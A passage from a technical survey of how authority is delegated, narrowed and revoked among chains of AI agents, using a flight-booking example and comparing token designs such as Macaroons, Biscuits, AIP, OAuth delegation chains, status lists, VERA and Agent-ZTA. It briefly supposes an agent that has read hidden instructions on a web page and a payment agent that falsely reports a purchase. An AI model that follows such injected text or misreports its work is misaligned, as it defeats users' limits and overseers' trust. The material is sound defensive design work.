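A child grant may be as broad as its parent, so a careless travel agent could pass on the full 400 euros until Tuesday and still meet every condition. Zhou and Zhang point out that a model may choose the scope, while cryptography only stops later agents from widening it. Attenuation limits how much Maria can lose from a bad choice, but the travel agent still has to choose a suitable scope.

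Budgets need an extra rule because two payment agents could each be granted 300 of Maria's 400 euros and together spend 600. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* requires that the budgets of all child agents active at the same time total no more than the parent has left. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) adds that narrowing can't determine which of two agents may use a right that only one can exercise, such as booking Maria's one flight. That requires a shared record, as running totals do.

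### When is one permission narrower than another?

To check the conditions, a service needs an ordering, a rule for deciding whether one permission fits inside another. Prices and times have an obvious ordering, and so do lists, since a list of one airline fits inside a list of that airline and another.

Permissions written in words are harder to compare. Suppose Maria's grant allows an agent to "book travel" and the payment agent's grant allows it to "buy a ticket". The second grant would also cover a concert ticket, which isn't travel, even though most people would call buying a ticket narrower. If the airline's software treats "book travel" as permission to make a reservation without charging a card, any purchase exceeds Maria's grant.

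One solution is to name permissions so that the names show which permissions include others. *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) uses names with dots, where "travel.*" covers every name that starts with "travel.". It covers "travel.ticket.buy" but not "travelinsurance.buy". A computer can compare such names easily, but somebody still has to decide that tickets belong under travel. If another company calls the same action "ticket.buy", "travel.*" doesn't cover it.

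Niyikiza (2026), in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, gives comparison rules for each type of limit and requires services to reject any pair of limits that the rules don't cover. For Maria's booking, they would work like this:

| Parent's limit | Child's limit | Valid? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 400 euros | At most 372 euros | Yes | A lower maximum is stricter |
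| At most 400 euros | No price limit | No | Leaving out a limit removes it |
| Airline or Other Airline | Airline | Yes | The child's list is part of the parent's |
| Airline or Other Airline | Anyone except Other Airline | No | The child's rule lets in companies that aren't on the parent's list |

Asor and Niyikiza disagree about added limits. Suppose the travel agent adds "economy class only", which Maria never mentioned. Asor's rules accept this because all of her limits are still there. Under Niyikiza's rules, a grant that lists the arguments a request must contain forbids all others. A child grant with an added "cabin" argument would allow requests that its parent forbids, so the service rejects the child grant. Both rules make sense within their own designs, but the same harmless restriction can be accepted by one airline and rejected by another.

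More expressive policies are harder to compare. *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu et al., 2026) allows policies in general languages such as Rego, which can state almost any condition. Liu, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no practical way to check whether one such policy permits only what another permits, and they let a service rely on the authorization server's signature instead.

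The paper's own example shows how narrowing can go wrong. An agent receives a policy that allows only the action "cart_op" and passes another agent a policy that allows "inventory_check" for item 123. Read literally, the child policy permits an action that the parent policy doesn't, although a person might see a stock check as part of managing a shopping cart.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) finds that a few early proposals all narrow authority at every handoff. There is still no settled way to state a task's scope so that machines can process it and users can understand it.

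### Checking a chain hop by hop

Each agent can sign a new grant for the next one and link it to the grant it received. Asor and Niyikiza use this method, and so does *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026). An issuer that the airline trusts signs the first token. Every later token contains a hash of its parent, and the last agent presents the whole chain. The agents don't have to contact an authorization server when they pass on work.

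Suppose the payment agent uses a third agent to charge Maria's card. In simplified form, the chain might be:

```
TOKEN 0, from Maria's provider to the travel agent
{
  "holder_key": "K-travel",
  "scopes": ["travel.search", "travel.ticket.*"],
  "max_price": "400 EUR",
  "payees": ["Airline", "Other Airline"],
  "exp": "Tuesday 08:30"
}

TOKEN 1, from the travel agent to the payment agent
{
  "holder_key": "K-payment",
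  "parent_hash": "hash of token 0",
  "scopes": ["travel.ticket.pay"],
  "max_price": "372 EUR",
  "payees": ["Airline"],
  "exp": "Monday 14:15"
}

TOKEN 2, from the payment agent to the card agent
{
  "holder_key": "K-card",
  "parent_hash": "hash of token 1",
  "scopes": ["travel.ticket.pay"],
  "max_price": "389 EUR",
  "payees": ["Airline"],
  "exp": "Monday 14:10"
}
```

The fare went up to 389 euros at 14:07, and the payment agent put the new price in token 2. Under Asor's procedure, the airline would make these checks and stop at the first failure:

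1. Every signature is valid, and the first token's signature comes from a trusted issuer.
2. Each child contains the correct hash of its parent, so nobody has moved it to a broader grant.
3. The tokens are in order, and the chain is no longer than the first token permits.
4. Each token's limits fit inside its parent's.
5. No token has expired, and no child outlasts its parent.
6. The card agent can prove that it holds the private key for "K-card".
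7. Nobody has revoked any of the tokens.
8. The requested purchase fits the last token.

The chain fails at step 4. Token 1 stays within token 0's limits, but token 2 raises the maximum from 372 to 389 euros. A service that compared only the first and last tokens would have accepted the purchase, because 389 euros is under Maria's 400-euro limit. But the payment agent had authority to spend only 372 euros, so it has to go back to the travel agent, which can sign a new grant at the higher price.

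*AgentCap* (2026) describes a check that runs from the last grant back to the first. If a grant gives more authority than the one before it, the check treats the grant as malformed rather than just refusing the request. The paper also requires an explicit rule about which types of agent may delegate to which. For example, a company could let travel agents delegate to payment agents but not to advertising agents.

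#### Gaps in the chain rules

Asor's steps don't specify whose key must verify the signatures on the later tokens. Niyikiza requires each signature to be verified with the holder's key from the parent token, so only the travel agent can sign token 1. Without this rule, someone who copied token 0 could write a child token for their own key, and it would pass all the other checks.

Both drafts also have a field called "del_max_depth", but they define depth differently. Maria's three-token chain needs a value of 3 under Asor's rule, which counts tokens, and 2 under Niyikiza's, which counts handovers between agents. Asor wants the drafts to converge, but they will need the same counting rule before their tokens can work together.

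The two designs also differ in how an agent proves it holds its key. Asor uses DPoP, which doesn't cover the price in the body of a request. In Niyikiza's design, the agent signs the tool's name and all its arguments, so nobody can change a price of 372 to 900 in transit.

Neil, a reviewer on the OAuth mailing list, objected in June that parent tokens remain valid after an agent narrows them, and asked what would stop the last agent in a chain from reusing an earlier one. Key binding largely prevents this. The card agent can see token 0 but can't use it at a service that requires proof of the travel agent's private key. The travel agent has that key, though, so it could still use token 0 to buy a second ticket while the payment agent is buying the first.

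### Recording a chain does not limit it

*Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that listing the agents in a delegation chain, as OAuth's nested "act" fields do, doesn't limit the authority each agent passes on.

Human Delegation Provenance (HDP) is designed as a recording system. *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) describes a token that begins with a person's approval and contains an identifier for that person, a plain-language statement of what they want, some limits and a session number. When an agent passes work to another, a new entry is added to the token with the agent's identifier, the time and a summary of the action.

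The signature on each entry covers all the entries before it. If someone changes an entry, its signature and all later ones become invalid. But an agent could delete the most recent entries without invalidating the remaining signatures, because no later signature covers the deleted entries.

A service can check the record offline with the issuer's public key and the session number, but none of the required checks compares the actions with the limits. If Maria approved 400 euros and the record shows a 900-euro purchase, every signature is still valid. Dalugoda leaves enforcement to other software, so the record wouldn't prevent the charge, though it could help Maria dispute it.

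In version 0.1, the issuer's key signs every entry, so the signature shows that the issuer recorded a handover, not that the payment agent made it. To add an entry, an agent must either ask the issuer to sign it or hold the issuer's private key. Having to ask removes some of the benefit of an offline system, and an agent with the key could forge the entire record. Dalugoda plans to give agents their own keys in the next version.

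Dalugoda estimates that a ten-entry token takes up 4 to 8 kilobytes and that a service can verify it in under 2 milliseconds, but reports no experiment for either figure.

### Asking the authorization server for a narrower token

With token exchange, the authorization server compares the permission requested for the payment agent with the original permission and refuses to grant anything broader. This is easy for the airline, which only has to trust the server. The server is also a natural place to keep a running total. But every handover needs a request to the server, so an outage stops all delegation, and the airline can't check the narrowing for itself.

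Liu and colleagues' June 2026 draft keeps the server but adds a signed record of each handover:

1. The travel agent sends the server its token, the payment agent's identifier and the permission it wants to pass on.
2. The server checks that the token is valid and allows delegation, that the new scope fits inside the old one, and that the payment agent is genuine.
3. The server may ask Maria to approve the handover. Liu and colleagues recommend this for unfamiliar agents, payments and handovers to other organizations.
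4. The server issues a token that identifies Maria as the user and the payment agent as the actor. It adds the new record to the front of a list called "delegation_chain".

The record might look like this:

```
{
  "delegator_id": "travel agent",
  "delegatee_id": "payment agent",
  "delegation_timestamp": "Monday 14:05",
  "scope": "travel.ticket.pay",
  "operation_summary": "Pay Airline 372 EUR for one seat",
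  "delegator_signature": "travel agent's signature",
  "as_signature": "authorization server's signature"
}
```

The airline checks that the agent receiving authority in one record is the agent passing it on in the next. It also checks that the final recipient matches the actor in the token. The server signs the whole token, so an agent can't hide a handover by deleting the record of it.

The server's signature is mandatory, but the scope is optional and the travel agent's signature is only recommended. If the records omit the scope, the airline sees only the final permission and must trust the server to have narrowed it at each handover. A dishonest server could also invent a handover and leave out the agent's signature, and an airline that doesn't require that signature wouldn't notice. An airline that wants to check the chain itself should require both fields.

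Liu and colleagues estimate that each record adds 500 to 1,000 bytes. A chain of five handovers, the maximum they recommend, could add 5 kilobytes to a token sent in a web header, where the limit is often 8 kilobytes. The server could store the chain and put only its address in the token, but the airline would then have to contact the server again. The draft expires on 8 December 2026 unless somebody updates it.

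### Adding restrictions offline

Arnar Birgisson and colleagues introduced Macaroons in 2014. Any holder of a Macaroon can add restrictions to it, but nobody can take them away. The format uses a keyed hash, which mixes a secret with a text so that only someone who knows the secret can calculate the result. With H for the keyed hash, Maria's permission could work like this:

```
tag 0 = H(airline's secret, "customer-4410: book one flight, at most 400 EUR")
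tag 1 = H(tag 0, "pay no more than 372 EUR")
tag 2 = H(tag 1, "expires Monday 14:15")
```

The travel agent receives the permission with tag 0. It adds two restrictions and passes the payment agent all the text, but only tag 2. The payment agent can add another restriction by hashing it with tag 2. It can't remove the expiry time, because it would need tag 1, which it can't calculate from tag 2. The airline recalculates the tags from its secret and checks that the last one matches. Then it checks that the purchase meets every restriction.

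*CAPMAS* (2026) applies Macaroons to agents. In its example, a coordinating agent restricts a token to project records and gives it to a manager agent, which makes the token read-only and gives it to a database agent.

Macaroons avoid much of the ordering problem because every restriction must hold. If the payment agent adds "pay no more than 900 EUR", the earlier, lower limit still applies and the new one has no effect. The airline only has to decide whether this purchase counts as both "buy a ticket" and "book travel", not whether the first always fits inside the second. It makes this check when the request arrives, whereas Niyikiza's structured limits let anyone with the chain check in advance that each grant is narrower than its parent.

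The main weakness of Macaroons is that anyone who can check one can also create one, because checking and creating use the same secret. Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, calls every verifier a potential forger. If two airlines shared a secret so that Maria's agent could buy from either, each could forge her permission for a purchase from the other.

Biscuits fix this with public-key signatures. Holders can still add restrictions offline, and an airline can check a Biscuit without being able to forge one. The restrictions are written in Datalog, a logic language that can combine several conditions, so every service that checks Biscuits needs software that can evaluate Datalog.

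#### Invocation-bound tokens

Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) builds on Biscuits. A Biscuit doesn't specify how to find an agent's public key or how to send the token to a tool, and AIP adds both. Its invocation-bound capability tokens contain three kinds of block:

- The authority block holds the original permission, a budget, an expiry time and the maximum number of delegations. The person's own system can sign it.
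- Each delegation block names the agents on both sides of a handover, narrows the permission and gives a reason for the handover. The agent that delegates signs it.
- An optional completion block contains a hash of the result and the cost. The agent that did the work signs it.

The completion block is the agent's own account of what it did, so a dishonest payment agent could report a purchase it never made unless another party checks the result and adds a signature.

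For a single handover, AIP uses an ordinary signed JWT, which is smaller than a Biscuit. The issuer has to replace the JWT with a Biscuit before an agent can delegate further. The budget sets a ceiling for each token but doesn't track how much has been spent. Prakash leaves that tally to the software that runs the agents.

#### Tests of AIP

Prakash wrote versions of AIP in Python and Rust and tested them on one computer with an Apple M3 Max chip.

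| Test | Number of runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verify a single-handover token | 1,000 | 356 bytes, 0.049 ms in Rust and 0.189 ms in Python |
| Verify a chain of five delegations | 100 | 2,448 bytes and 0.745 ms in Rust, 2,196 bytes and 0.447 ms in Python |
| Call a tool over a local web connection | 100 per setup | 0.30 ms without authentication, 0.52 ms with a single-handover token, 0.48 ms with a chained token |
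| Delegate between two agents using Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | AIP took 2.35 ms of about 2,749 ms |
| Try to widen a permission, budget or expiry time | 100 | AIP rejected all 100 |
| Try six kinds of attack | 100 per kind | AIP rejected all 600, plain signed JWTs rejected 400, and unsigned requests had no protection |

The time spent on signatures is negligible compared with the seconds a language model needs. The first time an agent contacts a real service, the service might also have to fetch the agent's public key over the internet, which would probably take longer than verifying the whole chain.

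The rejection rates are less informative. Prakash designed both the protocol and the attacks, and each attack breaks a rule that AIP already contains. Repeating the same forbidden request 100 times mostly shows that the software is consistent. The plain JWTs failed to stop agents from exceeding the delegation limit or omitting the reason for a handover because they have no such limit and don't require a reason. An attacker could also satisfy AIP's rule about reasons by giving a meaningless one. A comparison with a working OAuth server would be more useful, and Prakash lists it as future work.

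### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Who narrows the permission | What the airline needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token exchange | Authorization server | The server's public key | Every handover depends on the server |
| Macaroon | Current holder | The secret that created the token | Anyone who can check a token can forge one |
| Biscuit | Current holder | The first issuer's public key | Every service needs Datalog software |
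| Linked signed grants | Current holder | The first issuer's public key and the whole chain | Everyone must agree on how to compare limits |

If one company runs all the agents, token exchange is probably the best choice, since developers already have the software and the server can enforce Maria's total. Biscuits and linked grants make more sense when agents delegate often or may be unable to reach the server.

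Another option is to look up the delegation when a request arrives. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) models delegation on contract law, where one party can transfer a duty to another under agreed conditions. The system stores each delegation as a link in a graph, so Maria would be linked to the travel agent, and the travel agent to the payment agent. Each link can carry conditions, such as an expiry time or a requirement to run on secure hardware.

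When the payment agent makes a request, the system checks for a valid path back to Maria and applies the company's existing access rules. This lets a permission depend on current circumstances. In one of Ibrahim and Li's examples, an employee lets an agent read her email only while it is inside the company network. The drawback is that every service needs up-to-date information from the graph. One company can arrange this for its own systems, but an airline has no obvious reason to rely on a graph run by a travel company it has never dealt with.

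### When the agents belong to different companies

Suppose the payment agent belongs to another company with its own authorization server. Liu and colleagues use identity chaining for this case. The travel company's server issues a signed grant that contains the delegation chain. If the payment company's server trusts the travel company's signing key, it checks the grant and issues a local token with no wider scope.

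Liu and colleagues give two inconsistent accounts of how services check the records from the first company. In one passage, services must check each record with the key of the server that issued it. In another, the receiving server signs the earlier records again, so services need only its key. Signing again is simpler, but services must then trust the receiving server that the travel company approved the handover.

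Reece separates two problems that arise when companies have no prior agreement. The payment company must obtain the travel company's public key, and it must establish that the key belongs to that company. The first is easy to automate, for example by publishing the key at a known web address. But an impostor can publish a key too, so somebody has to connect the key to the real company at first contact, and no protocol can remove that step. The companies don't have to repeat it for every booking, because the travel company can use its old key to vouch for a new one.

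Linked grants have the same problem. The payment company can check the chain without calling the travel company, as Reece recommends, but it still has to decide whether to trust the issuer of the first token.

Reece also sets requirements beyond price and expiry. An agent in the middle of the chain must not be able to replace Maria with another customer. The airline must check what Maria is entitled to as well as what the agent may do. Otherwise, an agent with permission to change bookings might change a stranger's. If Maria wants to approve every purchase over 300 euros, no agent may drop that condition when it delegates, and a service that doesn't recognize the condition must refuse the purchase.

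A Macaroon's holder can pass a narrower version to anyone, but the company that supplied the data may also want to limit who receives it. An airline, for example, might not want the travel company to share booking records with an unknown subcontractor. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) proposes that data owners set an upper limit on what any subagent may receive. Each subagent would get proof of its identity and its place in the delegation chain, and the owner's rules would determine its rights when it made a request. Nobody has evaluated this design yet.

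Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InterSAGE*, give companies a common party to trust, a Global Agent Registry. The registry signs an identity card for each agent with the maximum set of capabilities it may ever use. An agent can create a child agent with a subset of its own capabilities, but only within the same organization. Agents from different organizations set up a session instead, and their capabilities in that session are:

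```
session = responder's policy ∩ requester's maximum ∩ responder's maximum
```

The symbol ∩ means that only the permissions common to all the sets remain. If the travel agent may search, book and pay, and the payment agent may pay and refund, the session allows only payment, and only if the payment agent's policy permits it. This prevents the travel agent from gaining the power to refund. The travel agent must also have permission to pay before it can ask a specialist to pay, even if Maria chose a separate payment agent to keep the travel agent away from her card.

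Zou and colleagues present InterSAGE as a conceptual design and report no benchmarks. Its security depends on an honest registry, so companies that don't share an authorization server would all have to trust the registry instead.

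## How is authority withdrawn before it expires?

At 14:06 on Monday, Maria learns that her meeting in Berlin is off and taps "cancel" in the travel agent's app. The payment agent already has its own credential, which lets it pay the airline 372 euros until 14:15. Tapping "cancel" doesn't change that credential, so an airline that checks only its signatures and expiry time will still sell the seat.

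Either the airline finds out about the cancellation within nine minutes, or the credential has to expire sooner. Designers can choose from four main methods:

| Method | Longest time a cancelled credential can still work | Load on the issuer | If the issuer goes offline | What the issuer learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short expiry | The credential's full lifetime | One renewal per agent per lifetime | Agents stop as their credentials expire | Which agents are active |
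| Introspection (asking at each use) | A moment, plus however long the service saves the answer | One question per use | The service must refuse or guess | Which service received which credential, and when |
| Status list | The time between updates, plus however long the service keeps its copy | One download per service per update | The service can use its copy until the copy expires | Which services download the list, but not whose credential they check |
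| Pushed alert | No fixed limit, because the alert may not arrive | One message per cancellation and service | No alerts go out | It must already know which services to alert |

### Short expiry

The issuer can give the payment agent a credential that lasts five minutes and replace it automatically while Maria's permission stands. When she cancels, the issuer stops replacing it. The airline only has to check the expiry time. Kasselman and colleagues describe short-lived credentials as an alternative to explicit revocation that is easier to manage in large automated systems.

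A shorter lifetime limits the damage but makes more work for the issuer. If N agents each renew once every L seconds, the issuer handles N/L renewals a second. For a million agents, that gives:

| Lifetime | Renewals per second |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 3,333 |
| 1 hour | 278 |
| 24 hours | 12 |

A large provider could probably handle 3,333 renewals a second, since the mandate checker that Lan and colleagues simulated handled 10,000 requests a second. But 3,333 is an average. If a million agents all start work at nine o'clock, their renewals will arrive in bursts unless the issuer staggers them.

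Outages are a bigger worry. With five-minute credentials, a 20-minute outage stops every agent. With hourly credentials and evenly spread renewals, it stops about a third of them.

Maria can't sign the renewals herself, because a new credential every five minutes would require 288 signatures a day. In a practical design, the provider holds her 24-hour grant and signs the five-minute credentials, much as OAuth uses a refresh token to obtain access tokens. The airline then relies on the provider's signature again.

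### Asking the issuer at each use

In OAuth, this method is called token introspection. When the payment agent presents its token, the airline sends it to the authorization server, which returns whether the token is still active and what it permits. If Maria cancelled a second ago, the airline finds out before it charges her card. If the airline saves the answer for ten minutes to avoid repeating the check, it could accept a cancelled token for up to ten minutes.

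The load depends on how busy the agents are, and idle agents add none. A million agents that each make one request a minute generate 16,667 queries a second, five times as many as five-minute renewals would generate.

When the authorization server is offline, airlines could sensibly refuse a 372-euro purchase but still allow fare searches, since blocking those would be excessive.

Introspection, like other checks at the provider, lets the issuer see which services Maria's agent uses. Kasselman and colleagues still prefer it when a token should reveal as little as possible, because the token is a meaningless string that hides her details from anyone else who sees it.

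### Status lists

A status list lets the airline download the status of many credentials at once. *Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) defines a format for OAuth tokens and similar credentials. The IETF has approved it and is preparing to publish it as an RFC. W3C's *Bitstring Status List v1.0* (Longley, Sporny and Steele) describes a similar format for verifiable credentials.

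The issuer gives each credential a position in a long row of bits, where 0 means valid and 1 means cancelled. It compresses the row, signs it and publishes it. In simplified form, the payment agent's credential and the list might contain:

```
IN THE PAYMENT AGENT'S CREDENTIAL
"status": {
  "status_list": { "idx": 48213, "uri": "address of list 7" }
}

STATUS LIST 7, signed by the issuer
{
  "sub": "address of list 7",
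  "iat": "Monday 14:05",
  "ttl": 300,
  "exp": "Monday 15:05",
  "status_list": { "bits": 1, "lst": "compressed row of bits" }
}
```

The airline downloads list 7, checks its signature and looks up bit 48,213. An issuer that uses two bits for each credential can also mark it as suspended, which would suit Maria if the meeting might still go ahead.

The lists are small because most of the bits are zeros, which compress well. According to Looker and colleagues, a list for a million credentials is 2.2 kilobytes if the issuer has cancelled 0.1% of them and 13.7 kilobytes at 1%. Listing the identifiers of the cancelled credentials instead would take 157.7 kilobytes at 1%. If 10,000 services download the 13.7-kilobyte list every five minutes, the issuer handles 33 downloads, or about 457 kilobytes, a second, however many purchases the agents make. Since the issuer signs the list, another company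 can host it without being able to alter it undetected.

#### How old can a list be?

The "ttl" field gives the number of seconds before a service should look for a newer list. A five-minute "ttl" can mean a delay of almost ten minutes. Suppose the issuer publishes lists at 14:05 and 14:10, and Maria cancels at 14:06. If the airline downloads the 14:05 list at 14:09 and keeps it for five minutes, it won't learn of the cancellation until 14:14, one minute before the payment agent's credential expires.

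Looker and colleagues recommend counting from the download because this spreads the load. For critical uses, they also allow services to count from the time the issuer created the list. In that case, the airline would look for a new list at 14:10.

The "exp" field sets the time after which nobody may rely on the list. If the issuer goes offline, the airline can use its copy until then, but after that it should reject any credential whose status it can't check. An example in the January revision has a "ttl" of 12 hours and an "exp" about 19 years after the list's creation. The example only illustrates the format, but a developer who copied its values could build a service that accepts an outdated list for that long.

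#### What the issuer and the airlines can see

The issuer can tell that the airline downloaded a list, perhaps from its network address, but not which of the million credentials the airline looked up. Looker and colleagues suggest having a separate company host the list so that the issuer doesn't see the download either. They also point out that a dishonest issuer could defeat this protection by giving each credential its own list. An airline that sees many credentials could notice this, because there would be almost as many lists as credentials.

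A credential's position in the list can also identify it. Two airlines that compare addresses and positions can tell they dealt with the same agent, and an airline can keep checking Maria's credential long after the sale. To prevent such comparisons, Looker and colleagues recommend batches of single-use credentials, each with its own position.

### Pushed alerts

The issuer can also tell services about a cancellation as soon as it happens. The OpenID Shared Signals Framework is a standard for companies to notify each other of security events. Its Continuous Access Evaluation Profile covers changes that affect access, such as the end of a session. In Kasselman and colleagues' design, any participant can subscribe to these notices, including the agent, the service and the language model's provider.

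Under their rules, an airline that receives notice of Maria's cancellation must stop using saved tokens and decisions that are no longer valid. It might end the agent's session, discard its tokens or check the policy again. The rules require this "without undue delay" but don't set a number of seconds.

If the issuer cancels 10,000 credentials a day and alerts ten services about each, it sends just over one message a second on average. An airline that receives no alert can't tell whether Maria still wants the flight or the alert got lost, unless it also tests the connection. The issuer also has to know which airlines to alert. Because Maria let her agent choose the airline, the issuer would have to alert every airline the agent might use or track which ones it contacts.

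Alerts work best alongside another method, such as short-lived credentials. An alert usually stops the payment agent within seconds. If the alert fails, the agent stops when its credential expires, at most five minutes later.

The IETF draft *Global Token Revocation* describes a much broader request, which would be useful if somebody had broken into Maria's account. It makes an authorization server cancel all of her tokens and require her to log in again. This would be excessive for a cancelled trip, because it would also stop every other agent that uses her tokens from that server.

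The acceptable delay depends on what an agent can do in the meantime. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, suggest estimating this as

operations after cancellation = operations per second × (time the service keeps its copy + delivery delay).

If the airline keeps its copy of the credential's status for five minutes and an update takes ten seconds to arrive, an agent that makes one payment a second could make 310 more payments after its authority is withdrawn. Maria's agent is allowed only one booking, so a shared record that enforces this limit reduces the damage more than a slightly faster alert would.

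### Cancelling a whole chain

If Maria cancels only the travel agent's credential, the payment agent and the card agent below it still have valid credentials of their own. Zhou and Zhang list this among the basic difficulties of controlling agents, because a delegated agent can keep working after its parent has changed plans.

Under cascading revocation, cancelling a grant also cancels everything below it. KYA-OS, a specification for agent identity and delegation formerly called MCP-I, includes this rule. The identity company Vouched created KYA-OS and donated it to the Decentralized Identity Foundation in March 2026. W3C's *CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* (2026) records a demonstration in which an agent could browse a shop freely, but the server blocked its checkout until the user approved a consent page. The approval created a delegation credential, and the purchase went through.

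Vouched's *Identity, Delegation & Proofs* describes the KYA-OS rule that revoking any delegation in a chain invalidates every delegation after it. Vouched's own service doesn't enforce this rule yet. It checks only the last delegation, so revoking the travel agent's delegation would leave the payment agent's working. Vouched's *Managing Delegations* warns customers not to rely on cascading revocation until the company adds support for chains. For now, someone has to find and revoke the payment agent's delegation separately.

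The gap is more serious for long grants, and Vouched lets developers create delegations that last up to 365 days. The agent must also sign a single-use proof for each request, typically valid for five minutes, but this requirement doesn't stop the payment agent because it can sign a new proof at any time.

Other parts of KYA-OS are more developed, at least in its documentation. DIF, the foundation that now hosts it, requires support for revocation at the second and third of three conformance levels. When the delegator and the verifier run separate systems, KYA-OS publishes revocations and suspensions in StatusList2021, an older form of W3C's status list. The description of the KYA-OS reference software lists cascading revocation as a feature but gives no test results.

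A full cascade makes more work for the airline, which has to check all three credentials in Maria's chain, perhaps with three different companies. If one company's status list is unavailable, the airline should refuse the purchase even if the other two credentials are valid. An authorization server that approves every handover could instead record who delegated to whom and cancel the whole chain. An individual IETF draft from July 2026 builds real-time cascading revocation on token exchange.

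### Agents with two sources of authority

Suppose Maria also has a hotel agent, which uses the same payment agent to book a weekend in Porto:

```
Maria ──> travel agent ──┐
                         ├──> payment agent ──> card agent
Maria ──> hotel agent ───┘
```

If the travel agent withdraws its grant to the payment agent, a simple cascade cancels the authority of both the payment agent and the card agent, and the Porto booking fails. The IETF's draft *OAuth Delegation Chain* (2026) covers only single-file chains and leaves converging paths like these to possible later extensions.

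VERA, which stands for Verifiable Edge Revocation for Agents, cancels a particular handover instead of an agent. It treats the handovers as arrows in a graph. An agent has authority if at least one unbroken path of valid arrows leads to it from a trusted starting point, such as Maria. With G for the graph and e for the cancelled arrow, the agents that lose authority are:

```
lost(e) = reach(G) \ reach(G without e)
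```

Here reach(G) is the set of agents that some path leads to, and the backslash means "except those in". An agent therefore loses its authority only if every path to it used the cancelled arrow. In Maria's case, the rule gives:

| Cancelled handover | Agents that lose authority |
|---|---|
| Travel agent to payment agent | None |
| Hotel agent to payment agent | None |
| Both of these | Payment agent and card agent |
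| Maria to travel agent | Travel agent |

For the two cancellations in the third row, a program has to remove both arrows before it looks for paths. If it works out each cancellation separately and adds up the results, it cancels nobody, because each calculation assumes the other path still exists.

The rule can also preserve authority that should be withdrawn. Maria wants the payment agent to pay for Porto but not for Berlin. If both grants simply allow it to charge her card, it could still pay for Berlin because of the path through the hotel agent. VERA records the resource, action and conditions of each handover, so a service can draw a separate graph for each permission. The Berlin graph then has no path through the hotel agent, and the payment agent loses its permission to pay for Berlin. Liu, Yu and Jiang acknowledge that authority tied to a particular path needs a different rule, as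 does authority that several people must approve.

#### How a service checks the result

The airline doesn't need the whole graph. For every agent that keeps its authority, VERA supplies a signed path that still works. For every agent that loses its authority, the company running that agent supplies a signed list of all the grants the agent has accepted. Without this list, a dishonest issuer could omit the hotel agent's grant and make the payment agent appear to have lost all its authority. Another signed list names every agent that originally had authority, so nobody can leave one out.

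#### Tests of VERA

Liu, Yu and Jiang ran workflows in LangGraph, a framework for building agents, and recorded who delegated to whom. They used 25 combinations of workflow and input and ran each 20 times, which produced 500 recordings and 2,000 signed delegations. In 13 of the 25 combinations, at least one agent received authority from more than one parent. They then cancelled 1,960 handovers one at a time under different rules:

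| Rule | Cancelled exactly the right agents | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| VERA | 100% | Needs signed evidence from every company |
| Recheck the complete graph | 100% | The service must hold the complete graph |
| Cancel the receiving agent and everything below it | 35.7% | Cancels shared agents that still have authority |
| Cascade only inside the company that cancels | 49.0% | Misses agents at other companies |

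In 320 cases, the agent had another valid source of authority. VERA preserved the agent's authority in all 320, while the simple cascade preserved it in none. In 880 cases, the cancellation should have reached another company, and the cascade limited to one company missed agents every time.

The tests define a correct result by VERA's own rule, so its perfect score is mainly evidence that the software works. The failure rates of the simpler rules are more informative, but they come from workflows the researchers chose. Liu, Yu and Jiang also examined 28 LangGraph applications by other developers and extracted 47 graphs, of which 31 contained an agent with more than one parent. The simple cascade gave the wrong result for 54.9% of the handovers in the 18 graphs without loops. Shared agents therefore seem common enough to matter, although the code alone can't show how often anyone would cancel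 those handovers.

Working out simultaneous cancellations separately also caused errors, missing at least one agent in about 21% of 39,991 sets of two to four cancellations on random graphs.

For a graph of 2,000 agents, VERA took 2.15 milliseconds to find which agents lost authority and 464 milliseconds to check the signatures. A service does this only when a cancellation arrives, not for every request. VERA also rejected all 500 cancellations signed by the wrong party and all 260 proofs with missing evidence. But VERA doesn't deliver the cancellation to the airline, which still requires a status list, an alert or some other method.

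### Restricting an agent without cancelling its credential

Now suppose Maria still wants the flight, but a security program reports that the travel agent has read a web page containing hidden instructions. Cancelling the whole chain might be an overreaction. Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, propose to leave the credentials alone and reduce what the agents may do for the time being:

```
allowed now = original grant ∩ allowed for this branch ∩ allowed by current policy
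```

A branch is the part of the work that depends on a particular chain of handovers. It can be in normal, restricted or jail mode. Jail mode permits only a few harmless actions. The policy takes into account whether the agents in the chain are normal, degraded or compromised. Because the policy only removes permissions, an agent that recovers can regain its original grant but nothing more.

Khan and Syed work through several cases. If the policy makes the travel agent's condition relevant to payments but not to looking up bookings, they would come out like this for the card agent:

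| Situation | Look up a booking | Charge the card |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent is normal | Allowed | Allowed |
| The travel agent is degraded | Allowed | Refused |
| No recent report on the travel agent | Allowed | Refused |
| The card agent has read hostile text, and its branch is in jail mode | Depends on the policy | Refused |
| An agent outside the chain is degraded | Allowed | Allowed |

Restrictions can spread in both directions. A problem at the card agent can restrict the payment agent, but only in work that depends on the affected branch, so the payment agent could still pay for Porto through a working card agent. Agent-ZTA also checks each request against only the one path that supports it, so a request to pay for Berlin can't use authority from the hotel agent's grant. This avoids the problem VERA has when permissions are too broad.

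Khan and Syed present these as worked examples and report no experiments. The design depends on another program to detect the attack, and if that program misses it, every permission stays in place. Refusing payments when a report is missing is safer than allowing them, but then an outage in the monitoring system stops legitimate purchases. An airline would also need some reason to believe security reports about a travel company's agent, and the travel company may not want to send them.

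### What cancellation can't undo

If the airline took the payment at 14:05, Maria's tap at 14:06 came too late. Cancelling the credential prevents another charge, but she needs a refund to recover her 372 euros, and a cheap fare may not be refundable. Agent-ZTA can't reverse a completed action either, and Khan and Syed don't assume that a system can stop one already in progress.

Zhou and Zhang note that an action can still be in a queue after its approval has ended. If the payment agent's request passes the airline's checks at 14:05 but waits in a queue until 14:08, the airline should check again just before it charges the card, in case the approval has been cancelled in the meantime.

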